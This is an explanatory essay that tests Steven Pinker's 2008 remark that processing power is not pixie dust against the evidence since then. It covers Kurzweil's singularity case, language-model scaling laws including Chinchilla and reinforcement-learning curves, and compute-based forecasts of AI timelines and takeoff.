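# Steven Pinker's remark that processing power is not pixie dust, and the evidence since 2008

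## What did Pinker say in 2008, and whom was he answering?

Steven Pinker is a Harvard psychologist who studies language and writes best-selling books about the mind. In June 2008 he gave a four-sentence statement about the technological singularity to IEEE Spectrum, the magazine of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. The singularity is a hypothetical point at which machine intelligence passes human intelligence and technological change escapes human prediction or control. Pinker saw "not the slightest reason to believe in a coming singularity", and he ended by saying, "Sheer processing power is not a pixie dust that magically solves all your problems." The shorter version, "processing power is not pixie dust", is a paraphrase that drops the word "sheer" and the clause about solving problems, both of which matter to what he meant.

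The statement ran on a page headed "Tech Luminaries Address Singularity", part of a special report called *The Singularity* (2008), with articles by Glenn Zorpette, John Horgan and others. The magazine had asked ten scientists, engineers and investors whether they expected a singularity or a conscious machine. A blog post of 30 May 2008, also titled *The Singularity* (2008), counted only three of them who expected a singularity within 70 years: the computer modeller John Casti, the software entrepreneur Eric Hahn and Jim Fruchterman, who ran a social enterprise. So Pinker was in the majority, though he stated his view more bluntly than most.

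Pinker named no opponent, but Zorpette, the editor of IEEE Spectrum, did. In *Waiting for the Rapture*, his introduction to the issue, Zorpette called the inventor Ray Kurzweil the leading spokesman for the version of the singularity that promises endless life, and wrote of Kurzweil's conclusion that "we all know it's wrong". Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, had made the best-known case for a singularity driven by growth in computing. It's reasonable to read Pinker's line about processing power as a reply to that case, though this is an inference from the context.

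### Compute, Moore's law and the intelligence explosion

Processing power is the number of calculations a machine can do per second. AI researchers now talk more about compute, the total number of calculations used to train or run a system. They usually count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications of numbers with a decimal point. Compute is processing power multiplied by running time, so Pinker's remark applies to compute with little change in meaning.

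People in 2008 expected processing power to keep rising because of Moore's law. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip maker Intel, observed that the number of components on the most economical chip was doubling every year, and he forecast 65,000 of them by 1975. The blog post *anticipating the singularity* (August 2008) quotes the forecast and adds that, with Moore's revised doubling time of about 24 months, the law had held roughly true for more than forty years. Forty years at that pace is twenty doublings, or about a millionfold increase in components.

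Faster chips alone do not amount to a singularity, and writers have differed on what else is needed. In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (1993), Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, put the creation of superhuman intelligence at the centre. He expected the means to create it within thirty years and the end of the human era shortly afterwards. Kurzweil defined the singularity as a period when technology changes so fast that it transforms human life irreversibly, with people merging with their machines along the way.

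An older argument, made by the statistician I. J. Good in 1965, has no premises about transistors or calculations per second. Good imagined a machine that far outdoes the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so the machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. There would then "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'", Good wrote in the passage that Kurzweil reprints. He assumed without showing that somebody would build the first such machine, and that each generation would improve on the last by enough to keep the process going.

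### What Kurzweil argued

Kurzweil's case goes roughly like this:

1. Computing grows exponentially, meaning that it multiplies by a constant factor in each period. Kurzweil put the doubling time at about a year, and thought that the growth rate was itself rising as the industry attracted more money.
2. Matching the human brain takes about 10 quadrillion calculations a second. In Forbes' *Long Live AI* (2005) he noted that IBM's Blue Gene/L supercomputer already managed 100 trillion, and he expected the full 10 quadrillion to cost $1,000 by around 2020.
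3. Brain scanners are improving exponentially too. Researchers will therefore work out the brain's methods by studying the brain, and will have good software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s.
4. With both hardware and software in hand, a computer will pass the Turing test, which asks whether its intelligence is distinguishable from a person's, by 2029.
5. Machines will then improve their own designs while computing keeps growing, and the singularity arrives around 2045.

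Horgan's article in the special report gets the brain figure by multiplying a quadrillion synapses (the connections between brain cells) by ten signals a second. Blue Gene/L was a factor of 100 short of the result, which is between six and seven doublings. Horgan also quotes the neurobiologist Steven Rose, who suspected that the brain also computes at scales above and below the synapse, such as through genes and hormones, so its true capacity might be many orders of magnitude higher. If the estimate were too low by a factor of a thousand, closing the gap would take ten more doublings, or ten years at Kurzweil's rate, so the forecast depends far more on the assumption of steady doubling than on the estimate of the brain.

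Kurzweil did not think that hardware would be enough, and he had said so before Pinker wrote for IEEE Spectrum. In *The Ascendance of Science and Technology* (2002) he granted that very fast computers wouldn't necessarily bring human intelligence, because "we need to have the software". In *One Half an Argument*, published on Edge, he called hardware capacity "a necessary but not sufficient condition" and estimated that software productivity doubled only about every six years, while the price-performance of processors doubled every year. In his 2005 book he gave separate dates for hardware and software, and his chapter of replies to critics has a section headed "The Criticism from Software".

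Kurzweil had used a magic metaphor before Pinker did. The prologue to his 2005 book compares technology to Harry Potter's spells: "Our incantations are the formulas and algorithms underlying our modern-day magic." He adds that if an incantation is slightly wrong, the magic weakens or fails. In this metaphor the magic comes from the algorithm, and Kurzweil insists that finding the right one is hard.

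Pinker's complaint does apply to one part of Kurzweil's argument, the reasoning behind the 2045 date. AI Impacts, a research project that reconstructs forecasts about AI, sets out that reasoning step by step. Kurzweil rejected the early 2030s because the expansion of intelligence wouldn't yet be profound enough. He chose the 2040s because he expected the computing capacity produced each year by then to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today. AI Impacts points out that he doesn't mention software in that prediction. He counts calculations and calls the total intelligence. Even someone who accepts everything he wrote about algorithms could fairly object that this step relies on "sheer processing power."

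### Testing Pinker's statement

Pinker makes three claims on the way to his conclusion. He says that being able to picture a future is no evidence that it's likely or even possible. This is true, and parts of Kurzweil's book deserve the reminder. Kurzweil writes that essentially all of the magic in the Potter stories will become real through the technologies he describes, quidditch included, and a reader could be forgiven for wanting more than a vivid scene. But his main argument rests on measurements of price, speed and scanner resolution. Somebody who thinks those curves will flatten, or that they measure the wrong thing, has a case to make. Pinker doesn't make it. (He had four sentences, to be fair.)

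Pinker then listed predictions he remembered from childhood, none of which had come true by 2008: domed and underwater cities, jet-pack commuting, mile-high buildings and nuclear-powered cars. He chose these examples because they failed, so they can't show how often forecasts come true. The most awkward counterexample came from Gordon Moore, one of the other nine people polled, whose 1965 forecast did come true and is about as old as the jet-pack predictions.

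Fruchterman, who was also polled, thought futurists were much more successful at predicting simple measures, such as Moore's law, than at predicting how people will live. If he was right, Kurzweil's hardware curve is the kind of forecast that tends to work, but his picture of life after 2045 belongs with the domed cities on Pinker's list. This seems a better objection than the one Pinker gave, and it probably explains whatever force his list has.

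The claim that processing power isn't enough is also true, but Kurzweil and his critics mostly agreed on it. They disagreed about when the software would come and whether neuroscience would deliver it. The critics had some grounds for doubt. Horgan quotes the neuroscientist Eric Kandel saying that "no one has the foggiest notion" how a brain makes a conscious mind. The May blog post reports that in another article in the issue, the biologist Gerry Rubin called understanding the fruit fly's brain a 20-year problem, and thought that solving it would bring researchers a fifth of the way to understanding the human mind. The pixie-dust remark doesn't answer Good. A critic of Good has to explain why a machine better than any human engineer couldn't build a better machine, and the speed of chips has little to do with that.

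These points don't justify Pinker's phrase "not the slightest reason". If human-level machine intelligence requires fast hardware, and that hardware is on the way, then one obstacle is disappearing, which is at least a weak reason to expect such intelligence. Pinker would have to show that the trends are no evidence at all, and his remarks about imagination, jet-packs and pixie dust, though roughly true, don't show that. He could have defended much more easily the claim that there isn't nearly enough reason to believe in a singularity by 2045.

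### Better arguments in the same issue

Other contributors addressed the arguments that Pinker passed over. Jeff Hawkins, who founded the handheld-computer company Palm and then a firm that modelled computer memory on the human neocortex, expected machines more intelligent than people, possibly soon. But he said in the special report that there would be "no runaway growth in intelligence". He argued that exponential growth uses up matter, energy and time exponentially, and that these run out. He also argued that intelligence comes largely from experience and training, so a bigger brain or a better algorithm won't produce it quickly. Both reasons address the loop in Good's argument, though Good's defenders can dispute them.

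In *Singular Simplicity* (2008), Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher of science at Darmstadt, attacked the reliance on measured trends. He argued that Moore's law had predicted well partly because the chip industry adopted it as a road map and spent vast sums on keeping to it. Its success therefore does not justify extending the curve indefinitely or applying it to biology and the study of the mind. His best example concerns devices that read signals from the brain. In 2002 people could use them to send a computer 2 bits a minute, and by 2006 they could send 40. Enthusiasts extended the trend and predicted that brain-to-computer communication would match speech by 2020. They ignored the hard limit, which was the intense concentration needed to send each bit. Nordmann spells out the kind of argument that Pinker only suggests when he says that processing power is not pixie dust.

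In the weaker half of his essay, Nordmann compares his own lifetime with his grandmother's, which ran from the 1880s to the 1960s, and finds that she saw far more change: electric light, cars, antibiotics, the atomic bomb. But he chose the inventions, just as Pinker chose the jet-packs, and readers replied in the comments with long lists of their own.

The remaining sceptics doubted the timing more than the possibility. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter thought a singularity might happen someday but not in the next couple of centuries, because life and intelligence are more complex than its advocates suppose. Moore called himself a sceptic and admitted he didn't know why, but he didn't see machines matching human hands and bodies even if they overtook people intellectually. The roboticist Rodney Brooks came closest to spelling out the point of Pinker's last sentence. He expected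 machines to reach human-level intelligence eventually, but strongly suspected they wouldn't before 2030. He wrote that growing computer power had made many problems easier, but that the field also needed fundamental breakthroughs. He listed abilities that were still missing, including the object recognition of a two-year-old and the language of a four-year-old, and thought the whole set might take 10 years or 100.

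Even Vinge, whose piece closed the issue and who stood by his prediction of a singularity by 2030, thought progress in hardware depended on software. He wrote that demand for better chips should continue "as long as the software people can successfully exploit Moore's Law". So by 2008 the most prominent believers had already conceded that processing power is useless without software.

### Two ways to read the last sentence

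Pinker's remark took a while to circulate. The May 2008 blog post named him among the ten but didn't quote him. In January 2013, Wikipedia's *Technological singularity* article listed Hawkins, Moore, the computer scientist John Holland and the technologist Jaron Lanier as prominent doubters, but not Pinker. By late 2026, general reference accounts did include him and quoted the statement in full, but they put it among criticisms of the singularity in general, separately from the objections to Kurzweil's charts. Being quoted there doesn't make the remark a standard rebuttal of Kurzweil.

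Quoted alone, the sentence is ambiguous because it isn't obvious whose problems Pinker meant. If he meant those of an engineer trying to build a thinking machine, his point is that more compute does not by itself produce intelligence. The setting favours this sufficiency reading, since the magazine had asked whether a singularity would happen. On the problem-solving reading, he meant everybody's problems, such as disease and poverty, and his point is that even great machine intelligence does not by itself solve them.

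The words "all your problems" sit more naturally with the problem-solving reading, and Pinker's later statements lean that way too. It also has a real target in Kurzweil, who opens his book with the conviction that for any quandary, from business and health to relationships and the great social challenges, "there is an idea that can enable us to prevail", and that people can find it. (He does allow that the singularity will also amplify humanity's destructive side.)

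A person can accept either reading and reject the other. Someone could believe that enough compute will produce any level of intelligence, but that a brilliant machine with an idea for a new drug would still have to wait years for the trial results. Someone else could believe that real superintelligence would cure everything, but that no number of chips will ever produce it.

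## Does more computing power by itself make AI more capable?

If Pinker's remark means only that computing power is not enough by itself, it is hard to deny, since chips with no program do nothing. The disagreement is about how much else people have to supply. Each new ability may need its own insight, or a few general methods may cover nearly everything once they have enough compute. If a few methods are enough, Pinker's remark is true but gives little reason to doubt that faster computers lead to much more capable machines.

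### The bitter lesson and the reply to it

Richard Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) makes the best-known case for general methods. Sutton helped to found reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. He argues that the main lesson of the first 70 years of AI research is that "general methods that leverage computation" are the most effective in the end, by a wide margin. The two methods he had in mind, search and learning, keep improving as compute grows. Search works through many possible moves or plans to see where they lead, and learning lets a program adjust itself from data or experience.

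Sutton argues that in several fields, building in human knowledge helped at first and then held progress back. The machine that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. Go programs succeeded 20 years later by combining search with learning from self-play. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, programs with built-in knowledge of words and the vocal tract lost to statistical models that did much more computation. In vision, neural networks have replaced programs written to look for edges and cylinders. He thinks researchers keep relying on built-in knowledge because compute barely changes during a single project, so their own knowledge looks like the only thing they can add.

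Sutton chose his cases, but they are hard to dismiss because chess, Go, speech and vision have been a large part of AI research.

Rodney Brooks, who had told IEEE Spectrum in 2008 that the field needed breakthroughs as well as faster machines, replied about a week later in *A Better Lesson* that human ingenuity had merely moved elsewhere. The designers of successful image networks had built in the fact that an object can appear anywhere in a picture. Brooks thought that making a network learn this from scratch would take many orders of magnitude more computation. The networks still lacked other human abilities, such as seeing an object's colour as constant in changing light. He thought this was why one network mistook a stop sign with tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. Engineers could fix that with more training images, but people would have to collect and label them, and Brooks called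 it "sleight of hand" to ignore that work.

Sutton and Brooks agree that the image networks have convolution built in, and Sutton's essay lists it among the few ideas that vision researchers kept. They disagree about whether to count it as human knowledge or as part of a general method. Brooks's more damaging claim was that most problems need their own network design and their own carefully prepared data. Language models have weakened that claim considerably, because one basic design, trained mostly on ordinary text that nobody labelled for the purpose, can now translate, write programs and sit exams.

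People wrote the text that language models learn from, however, and this bothers Sutton himself. In the September 2025 podcast episode *Richard Sutton*, Dwarkesh Patel asked him whether language models were an instance of the bitter lesson. Sutton said that they clearly use massive computation, but that "they're also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models, because such systems can keep gathering data after language models have used up the data on the internet.

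Patel asked why a language model couldn't be the starting point for learning from experience. Sutton granted that it could in principle, but said that researchers who start from human knowledge have always ended up locked into it. When Patel brought up the models' gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad, Sutton answered that mathematics is closer to planning, whereas a system has to learn how the physical world responds to its actions. So Sutton, who wrote "The Bitter Lesson", doesn't believe that more compute will be enough for language models, the method the industry has spent the most on.

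### What ten times the compute buys

We can see from history that methods that use a lot of compute tend to outperform others, but not how much a given amount of compute helps. Researchers have measured that for language models. A language model predicts the next token in a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, so that it gives a higher probability to the tokens that actually come next.

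Loss measures the error that remains in a model's predictions. To calculate it, researchers take the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave each correct token, then average the results. A loss of 3 means the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about 5%, and a loss of 2 means about 14%. Training takes roughly six floating-point operations per parameter per token, so the compute needed to train a model with N parameters on D tokens of text is about 6 × N × D.

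Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of web text. They used transformers, the network design behind almost all of today's language models. When they spent compute efficiently and had enough text, loss followed a simple formula across eight orders of magnitude of compute:

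L = (C₀ / C)^0.050

Here L is loss, C is compute, and C₀ is a constant that depends on details such as the vocabulary. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89. A model with a loss of 3.0 would improve to 2.67, and another tenfold increase would bring it to 2.38. More compute reliably lowers the loss, but halving it takes 20 doublings of compute, as many as there were in the first 40 years of Moore's law.

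Kaplan and colleagues also gave Sutton's side some support. Among transformers of the same size, the ratio of width to depth could vary by a factor of 40 with little change in loss, so tinkering with the network's shape hardly mattered. But the type of network did matter, because an LSTM, an older design, matched a transformer trained on the same data on tokens near the start of a passage and fell behind on later ones. Making a model bigger also brought diminishing gains when the team held the amount of text fixed.

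### Two models on one budget

The formula did not specify how to divide a computing budget between a bigger model and more text. Kaplan's team advised putting most of it into size. Given ten times the compute, they recommended making the model 5.5 times larger and training it on only 1.8 times as much text. Several developers built very large models this way. DeepMind's Gopher, for example, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens.

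Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and concluded that model size and the amount of training text should grow in equal proportion. They attributed their disagreement with Kaplan's team partly to the learning rate, which sets how large an adjustment the model makes at each step. Training works best when the rate shrinks on a schedule that matches the length of the run. Kaplan's team had used the same schedule for every model, so shorter runs gave worse results than they could have.

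Hoffmann's team summed up its results in a formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the loss.
- E is the loss of a perfect predictor. It's above zero because nobody can predict text with certainty.
- N is the number of parameters, and A/N^α is the extra loss from having a finite model.
- D is the number of training tokens, and B/D^β is the extra loss from having finite training text.
- A, B, α and β are constants that the researchers fitted to their data. A and B set the size of the two penalties, and α and β set how fast they shrink.

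The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. With Gopher's figures, the formula gives a size penalty of 0.052 and a data penalty of 0.251. Extra text could therefore improve Gopher far more than extra parameters could. To test this, the team trained Chinchilla, which is a quarter of Gopher's size, on more than four times as much text.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
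| Parameters (N) | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens (D) | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Compute (6 × N × D) | 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP | 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Size penalty, published fit | 0.052 | 0.083 |
| Data penalty, published fit | 0.251 | 0.163 |
| Predicted loss, published fit | 1.99 | 1.94 |
| Predicted loss, corrected fit | 2.00 | 1.97 |

As predicted, Chinchilla had a lower loss than Gopher on all 19 kinds of text in a standard test collection. It also averaged 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, against Gopher's 60.0%. Not quite all of the improvement came from better allocation, because Hoffmann and colleagues also switched to a better training algorithm and stored some numbers at higher precision. Still, this is about the cleanest evidence available for the sufficiency reading, because the two models used about the same compute and Chinchilla was clearly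 better mainly because its makers had a better idea of how to use it.

The last row of the table reflects a later correction. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 data points from the positions and colours of the dots in one of the original charts, and fitted the formula again. They had noticed that margins of error as narrow as the published ones would have required over 600,000 training runs, while Hoffmann's team had probably done fewer than 500. The original fitting program stopped too early because it averaged errors where it should have added them. Rounding β in the published paper added to the error.

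The corrected values are E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.35 and β = 0.37. They roughly halve the predicted gap between the two models, but they strengthen the practical advice. The corrected formula implies about 20 tokens per parameter, which matches the ratio Chinchilla used, whereas the published formula implied about 70.

Researchers still disagree about the details. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the advice on splitting a budget holds up when the analysis changes. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) reports systematic biases in the most popular of the original fitting methods. *Skaling* (2026) offers a different formula, whose error in predicting the loss of larger models was about a third as large on one set of training runs. These disputes matter for forecasting very large runs, but they don't undermine the finding that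 loss falls predictably.

The corrected formula also predicts diminishing returns. Suppose that a developer gave Chinchilla ten times the compute, using about 3.2 times the parameters and 3.2 times the text. The predicted loss would fall from 1.97 to 1.92, or less than 3%. Because no model can remove E, that drop is about a third of the loss that could be removed. The developer would also have to find more text. By one of Hoffmann and colleagues' estimates, a model with a trillion parameters should train on about 21 trillion tokens, 15 times what Chinchilla used.

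### Why loss doesn't tell you which abilities appear

A 3% fall in loss might be trivial for some purposes, but a model could become much better at algebra with hardly any effect on its loss. Loss is an average over every token, and most tokens in ordinary text don't test any ability that people care about.

When a task has many steps, a gradual improvement in prediction can look like the sudden arrival of a skill. If a model gets each step of a ten-step calculation right 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets the whole calculation right about 35% of the time. If it gets each step right 99% of the time, that rises to about 90%.

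Loss and ability can be loosely connected, so a developer can know roughly what loss a given compute budget will produce and still be surprised by what the model can do. Chinchilla predicted mathematical text better than Gopher did, yet scored lower on college mathematics. It improved on 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects but also scored lower on formal logic, econometrics and moral scenarios. Its unprompted text was about as toxic as Gopher's. A group of 73 forecasters had expected the best MMLU score to reach 63.4% by June 2023, and Chinchilla passed that more than a year early.

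### Reinforcement learning has a ceiling

Since 2024, developers have put a growing share of their compute into reinforcement learning, which they apply after a model has learned to predict text. The model writes many attempts at a problem, a program checks the answers, and training makes successful attempts more likely. This is close to what Patel proposed to Sutton, at least for problems whose answers a program can check.

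Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) on finding out how such training scales. Most of their experiments used a model with 8 billion parameters and a set of mathematics problems, with 1,000 problems held back for testing. The share of test problems solved followed an S-shaped curve, which in slightly simplified notation is:

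R = R₀ + (R_max − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^s)

R is the success rate after training with compute C, R₀ is the rate at the start, and R_max is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute that gives half of the possible gain, and s sets how steeply the curve climbs. The team measured an s of about 2 for its best recipe. At that value, twice C_mid gives 80% of the gain and ten times C_mid gives 99%. Beyond that point, more compute adds almost nothing unless somebody changes the model or the recipe. The team also fitted the curve to the first half of a run of 100,000 GPU-hours, and the results from the second half were close to the curve's forecast.

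Some changes raised the ceiling. A larger model beat the 8-billion-parameter model's final score using a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed progress at first but raised the ceiling, as did using larger batches of problems. Other changes mostly affected speed. For example, keeping the chips that generate attempts busy while other chips update the model let it reach roughly the same ceiling with less compute.

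A few changes are hard to classify because their effect depended on the rest of the recipe. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 in the early experiments. When Khatri and colleagues tested removing it from their finished recipe, they found that it still helped the larger model but made little difference to the smaller one. Removing any one ingredient from the finished recipe mainly slowed improvement.

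These results give some support to both Pinker and Sutton. A fixed model with a fixed recipe eventually stops improving however long it trains, as we would expect on the sufficiency reading. But two of the most dependable ways to raise its performance ceiling, a bigger model and longer reasoning, also use more compute. The team also found that some recipes that looked better with little compute did worse with a lot, a smaller-scale example of Sutton's lesson.

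The results mostly concern mathematics problems similar to those in training. With small batches, scores on held-back problems of this kind kept rising while scores on outside tests stalled, so rising scores on the held-back problems don't guarantee a broader ability.

### The recent rise in general capability

Longer reasoning also uses more compute for each question, and models built to reason this way have improved quickly. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023 and GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024, while the trend for non-reasoning models was 6 points a year. In Epoch's data to 1 September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June, had the top score of 162.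 Extending the trend for reasoning models to 12 November gives about 168, with a 90% range of 164 to 174.

An index like this doesn't show how individual abilities change. The index rose from 150 to 162 between Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Fable 5, which were released less than seven months apart. The technology news site The Decoder reports that over the same period, the company's score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, went from under 10% to 88%.

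The index also doesn't isolate compute, because new models differ from old ones in data, training methods and reasoning time as well. The three sizes of Llama 3.1, which Meta released on the same day in July 2024, allow a rough comparison. The version with 8 billion parameters scored 115, the 70 billion version 125 and the 405 billion version 129. If Meta trained them on similar amounts of text, the largest used about 50 times as much compute as the smallest and scored 14 points higher, with most of the gain coming between the 8 and 70 billion versions. The best models now gain that much in a year. Unless developers have been increasing their compute about 50-fold every year, better methods and data must explain a good part of the rise.

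If Pinker meant that processing power isn't enough by itself, he was right. People also had to invent the transformer and work out that Gopher needed more text. But developers with a suitable method and enough data can lower loss by using more compute, and can estimate fairly well in advance by how much, though each further reduction takes more compute than the last. Anyone who took the remark to mean that faster computers would make little difference to AI was badly mistaken.

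## Can computing trends predict when advanced AI will arrive?

Forecasters who use computing trends to predict AI estimate how much compute a capability needs, project how much people will be able to afford each year, and find the first year when they can afford enough. Kurzweil got his dates this way, and so did Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. In his book *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec estimated the brain's computing power at about 10 trillion operations a second and expected a $1,000 computer to match it by 2030.

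Moravec revised the estimate ten years later. In a chapter he posted online, *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, he started from the retina, the layer of cells at the back of the eye. A robot vision program took about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement. The retina makes about a million such detections ten times a second, so matching it takes a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated that matching the brain would take 100 trillion instructions a second. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he predicted that cheap machines would reach this level in the 2020s.

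The new figure was ten times his 1988 estimate and a hundred times the trillion operations that, according to *Robot Predictions Evolution*, he first wrote up in 1974. He still moved the date forward because computers had improved faster than he had assumed. The hardware arrived roughly on time. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a $1,600 graphics card from 2022, does about 80 trillion floating-point operations a second, but the card alone does not provide a human-level mind.

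Moravec had estimated the compute needed to run such a mind, not to train one. For the software, he relied on an observation that AI performance "tends to improve at the same pace" as researchers get faster hardware. Pinker's remark is therefore a stronger objection to his forecast than to any of the others here.

### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, forecast training compute instead. Her 2020 report, which she circulated as a *Draft report on AI timelines*, concerns transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She estimated the compute needed to train it with the algorithms of 2020 by comparing training with several biological processes, which she called anchors:

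- **Lifetime:** Training takes as much compute as a brain uses while a person grows up. At 10¹⁵ FLOP a second for a billion seconds, or about 32 years, that's 10²⁴ FLOP.
- **Neural network:** Training takes as much compute as scaling trends imply for a network about as powerful as the brain. Cotra used three versions, because a model needs more compute if it must act for a long time before finding out how well it did.
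- **Genome:** The model has about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes of information.
- **Evolution:** Training takes as much compute as all the nervous systems in our evolutionary history used, or about 10⁴¹ FLOP.

The lifetime and evolution anchors differ by a factor of 10¹⁷, so the forecast depends heavily on how much weight each anchor gets. Cotra spread 90% of her probability across the anchors and, according to Epoch AI's summary of her report, kept the other 10% for the possibility that all of them were far too low.

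She then projected how much compute the biggest developers could afford. She expected the price of compute to halve about every two and a half years, better algorithms to halve the compute needed every two to three years, and spending on training to keep rising. For each year she calculated the probability that affordable compute would exceed the requirement. That probability passed 50% around 2050. In 2022 she moved her own median estimate earlier, to about 2040.

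In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the blogger Scott Alexander credits Cotra with foreseeing that scaling would work and predicting the current AI boom. But he thinks a date in the 2050s "no longer seems plausible", and says current opinion ranges from the late 2020s to the 2040s. Later measurements suggest that one of her inputs, the rate at which algorithms improve, was much too slow.

### Counting ideas as extra compute

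Cotra's method addresses Pinker's objection by counting better algorithms as well as faster chips. It uses effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gain from algorithmic progress since a reference year. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP. Two years later, the developer uses 10²⁶ FLOP, and better algorithms need only an eighth of the compute for the same performance. Physical compute has grown tenfold, but effective compute has grown 80-fold, to the equivalent of 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP with the first year's algorithms.

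The eightfold gain in that example matches the best-known estimate of how fast algorithms improve. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. They fitted a version of the Chinchilla formula in which newer models perform better than older ones of the same size trained on the same amount of text. They found that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months.

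The speed of algorithmic progress makes a large difference to a forecast. A capability that needs a million times more effective compute than anyone can afford today is about 20 doublings away. If spending stays flat, and hardware and algorithms each double effective compute every two and a half years, the wait is 25 years. If algorithms double it every eight months instead, the wait is less than 11 years.

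Even at that pace, algorithms contributed less than physical compute did. Ho and colleagues' trend implies a gain of about 22,000-fold from algorithms between 2014 and 2023, while the physical compute in large training runs grew about a millionfold. In a separate calculation, which averaged each factor's contribution to better predictions, compute scaling accounted for 60 to 95% of the improvement. The team warned that they had never directly observed a gain anywhere near 22,000-fold. Developers had tended to adopt new methods and bigger computers at the same time, making their effects hard to separate.

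Effective compute only partly answers Pinker, though. Forecasters who use it assume that people will keep finding ideas at about the past rate, and that these will be the kind that advanced AI needs. If some missing ability depends on an insight that nobody is close to having, forecasters can't tell that from a smooth curve.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain. They took a small modern transformer, replaced its newer components with older ones, and measured how much more compute it needed. Most changes raised the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The improvements also overlapped. The separate gains, including the one from switching away from the older LSTM design, multiply to 21.7-fold, but the team measured only 7.9-fold when it combined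 the improvements.

Most of the missing progress seems to come from changes whose value grows with scale. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a fairly easy loss target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues extended this trend to 2023 compute budgets and estimated a 352-fold gain from switching to transformers. Dividing compute between model size and text as the Chinchilla team advised multiplied the gain by 3.7, and all the changes that didn't depend on scale multiplied it by another 2.6. The total is about 3,360-fold, and the transformer and the Chinchilla advice account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale.

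This makes it harder to separate gains from algorithms and gains from hardware when measuring effective compute. The transformer's advantage grew from 8-fold to 29-fold only because the comparison used more compute, with no change to the transformer itself. It makes little sense to credit that increase to the idea or the chips alone, since a lab would have needed both to get it.

The measured rate of progress also depends on which design is used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever-larger transformers that all use mixture-of-experts, a design that activates only part of the network for each token. Their efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but it stays at twice that of ordinary transformers. A forecaster who extended the 63% trend would be predicting a steady supply of new ideas, even though the models in the series introduce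 no new ideas as they grow.

The experiments used models with at most 29 million parameters, so the 352-fold figure is an extrapolation over several orders of magnitude. The team also didn't test improvements in data, or in reasoning and reinforcement learning, where much recent progress has happened. But if the finding holds even roughly, a slowdown in chip supply would both slow the growth of physical compute and shrink the gains from new methods.

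### Could AI researchers do without more chips?

Most of these forecasts assume that people make algorithmic progress at a steady rate. Tom Davidson, another Open Philanthropy researcher, dropped that assumption in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). In his model, AI gradually takes over tasks, including research on chips and algorithms, which makes effective compute grow faster. Davidson focused on the time between AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them. His median estimate was about three years.

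Davidson's loop is a version of Good's argument that specifies rates. It's strongest if AI systems doing research can speed up progress using existing chips. Critics reply that testing ideas requires chips, so a million brilliant researchers sharing one small computer would spend most of their time waiting for results.

Economists describe this dispute with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily one input can replace another. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute, and a lab responds by raising its ratio of compute to researchers by 2%, the elasticity is 2. When the elasticity is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. Below 1, they are complements, and the scarce input limits output. At zero, the lab needs them in a fixed ratio, just as every car needs four wheels.

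In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated this number from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When they counted compute in raw FLOP, they got 2.58, so researchers could largely replace chips. When they counted the number of experiments a lab could run at close to the size of its best model, they got −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

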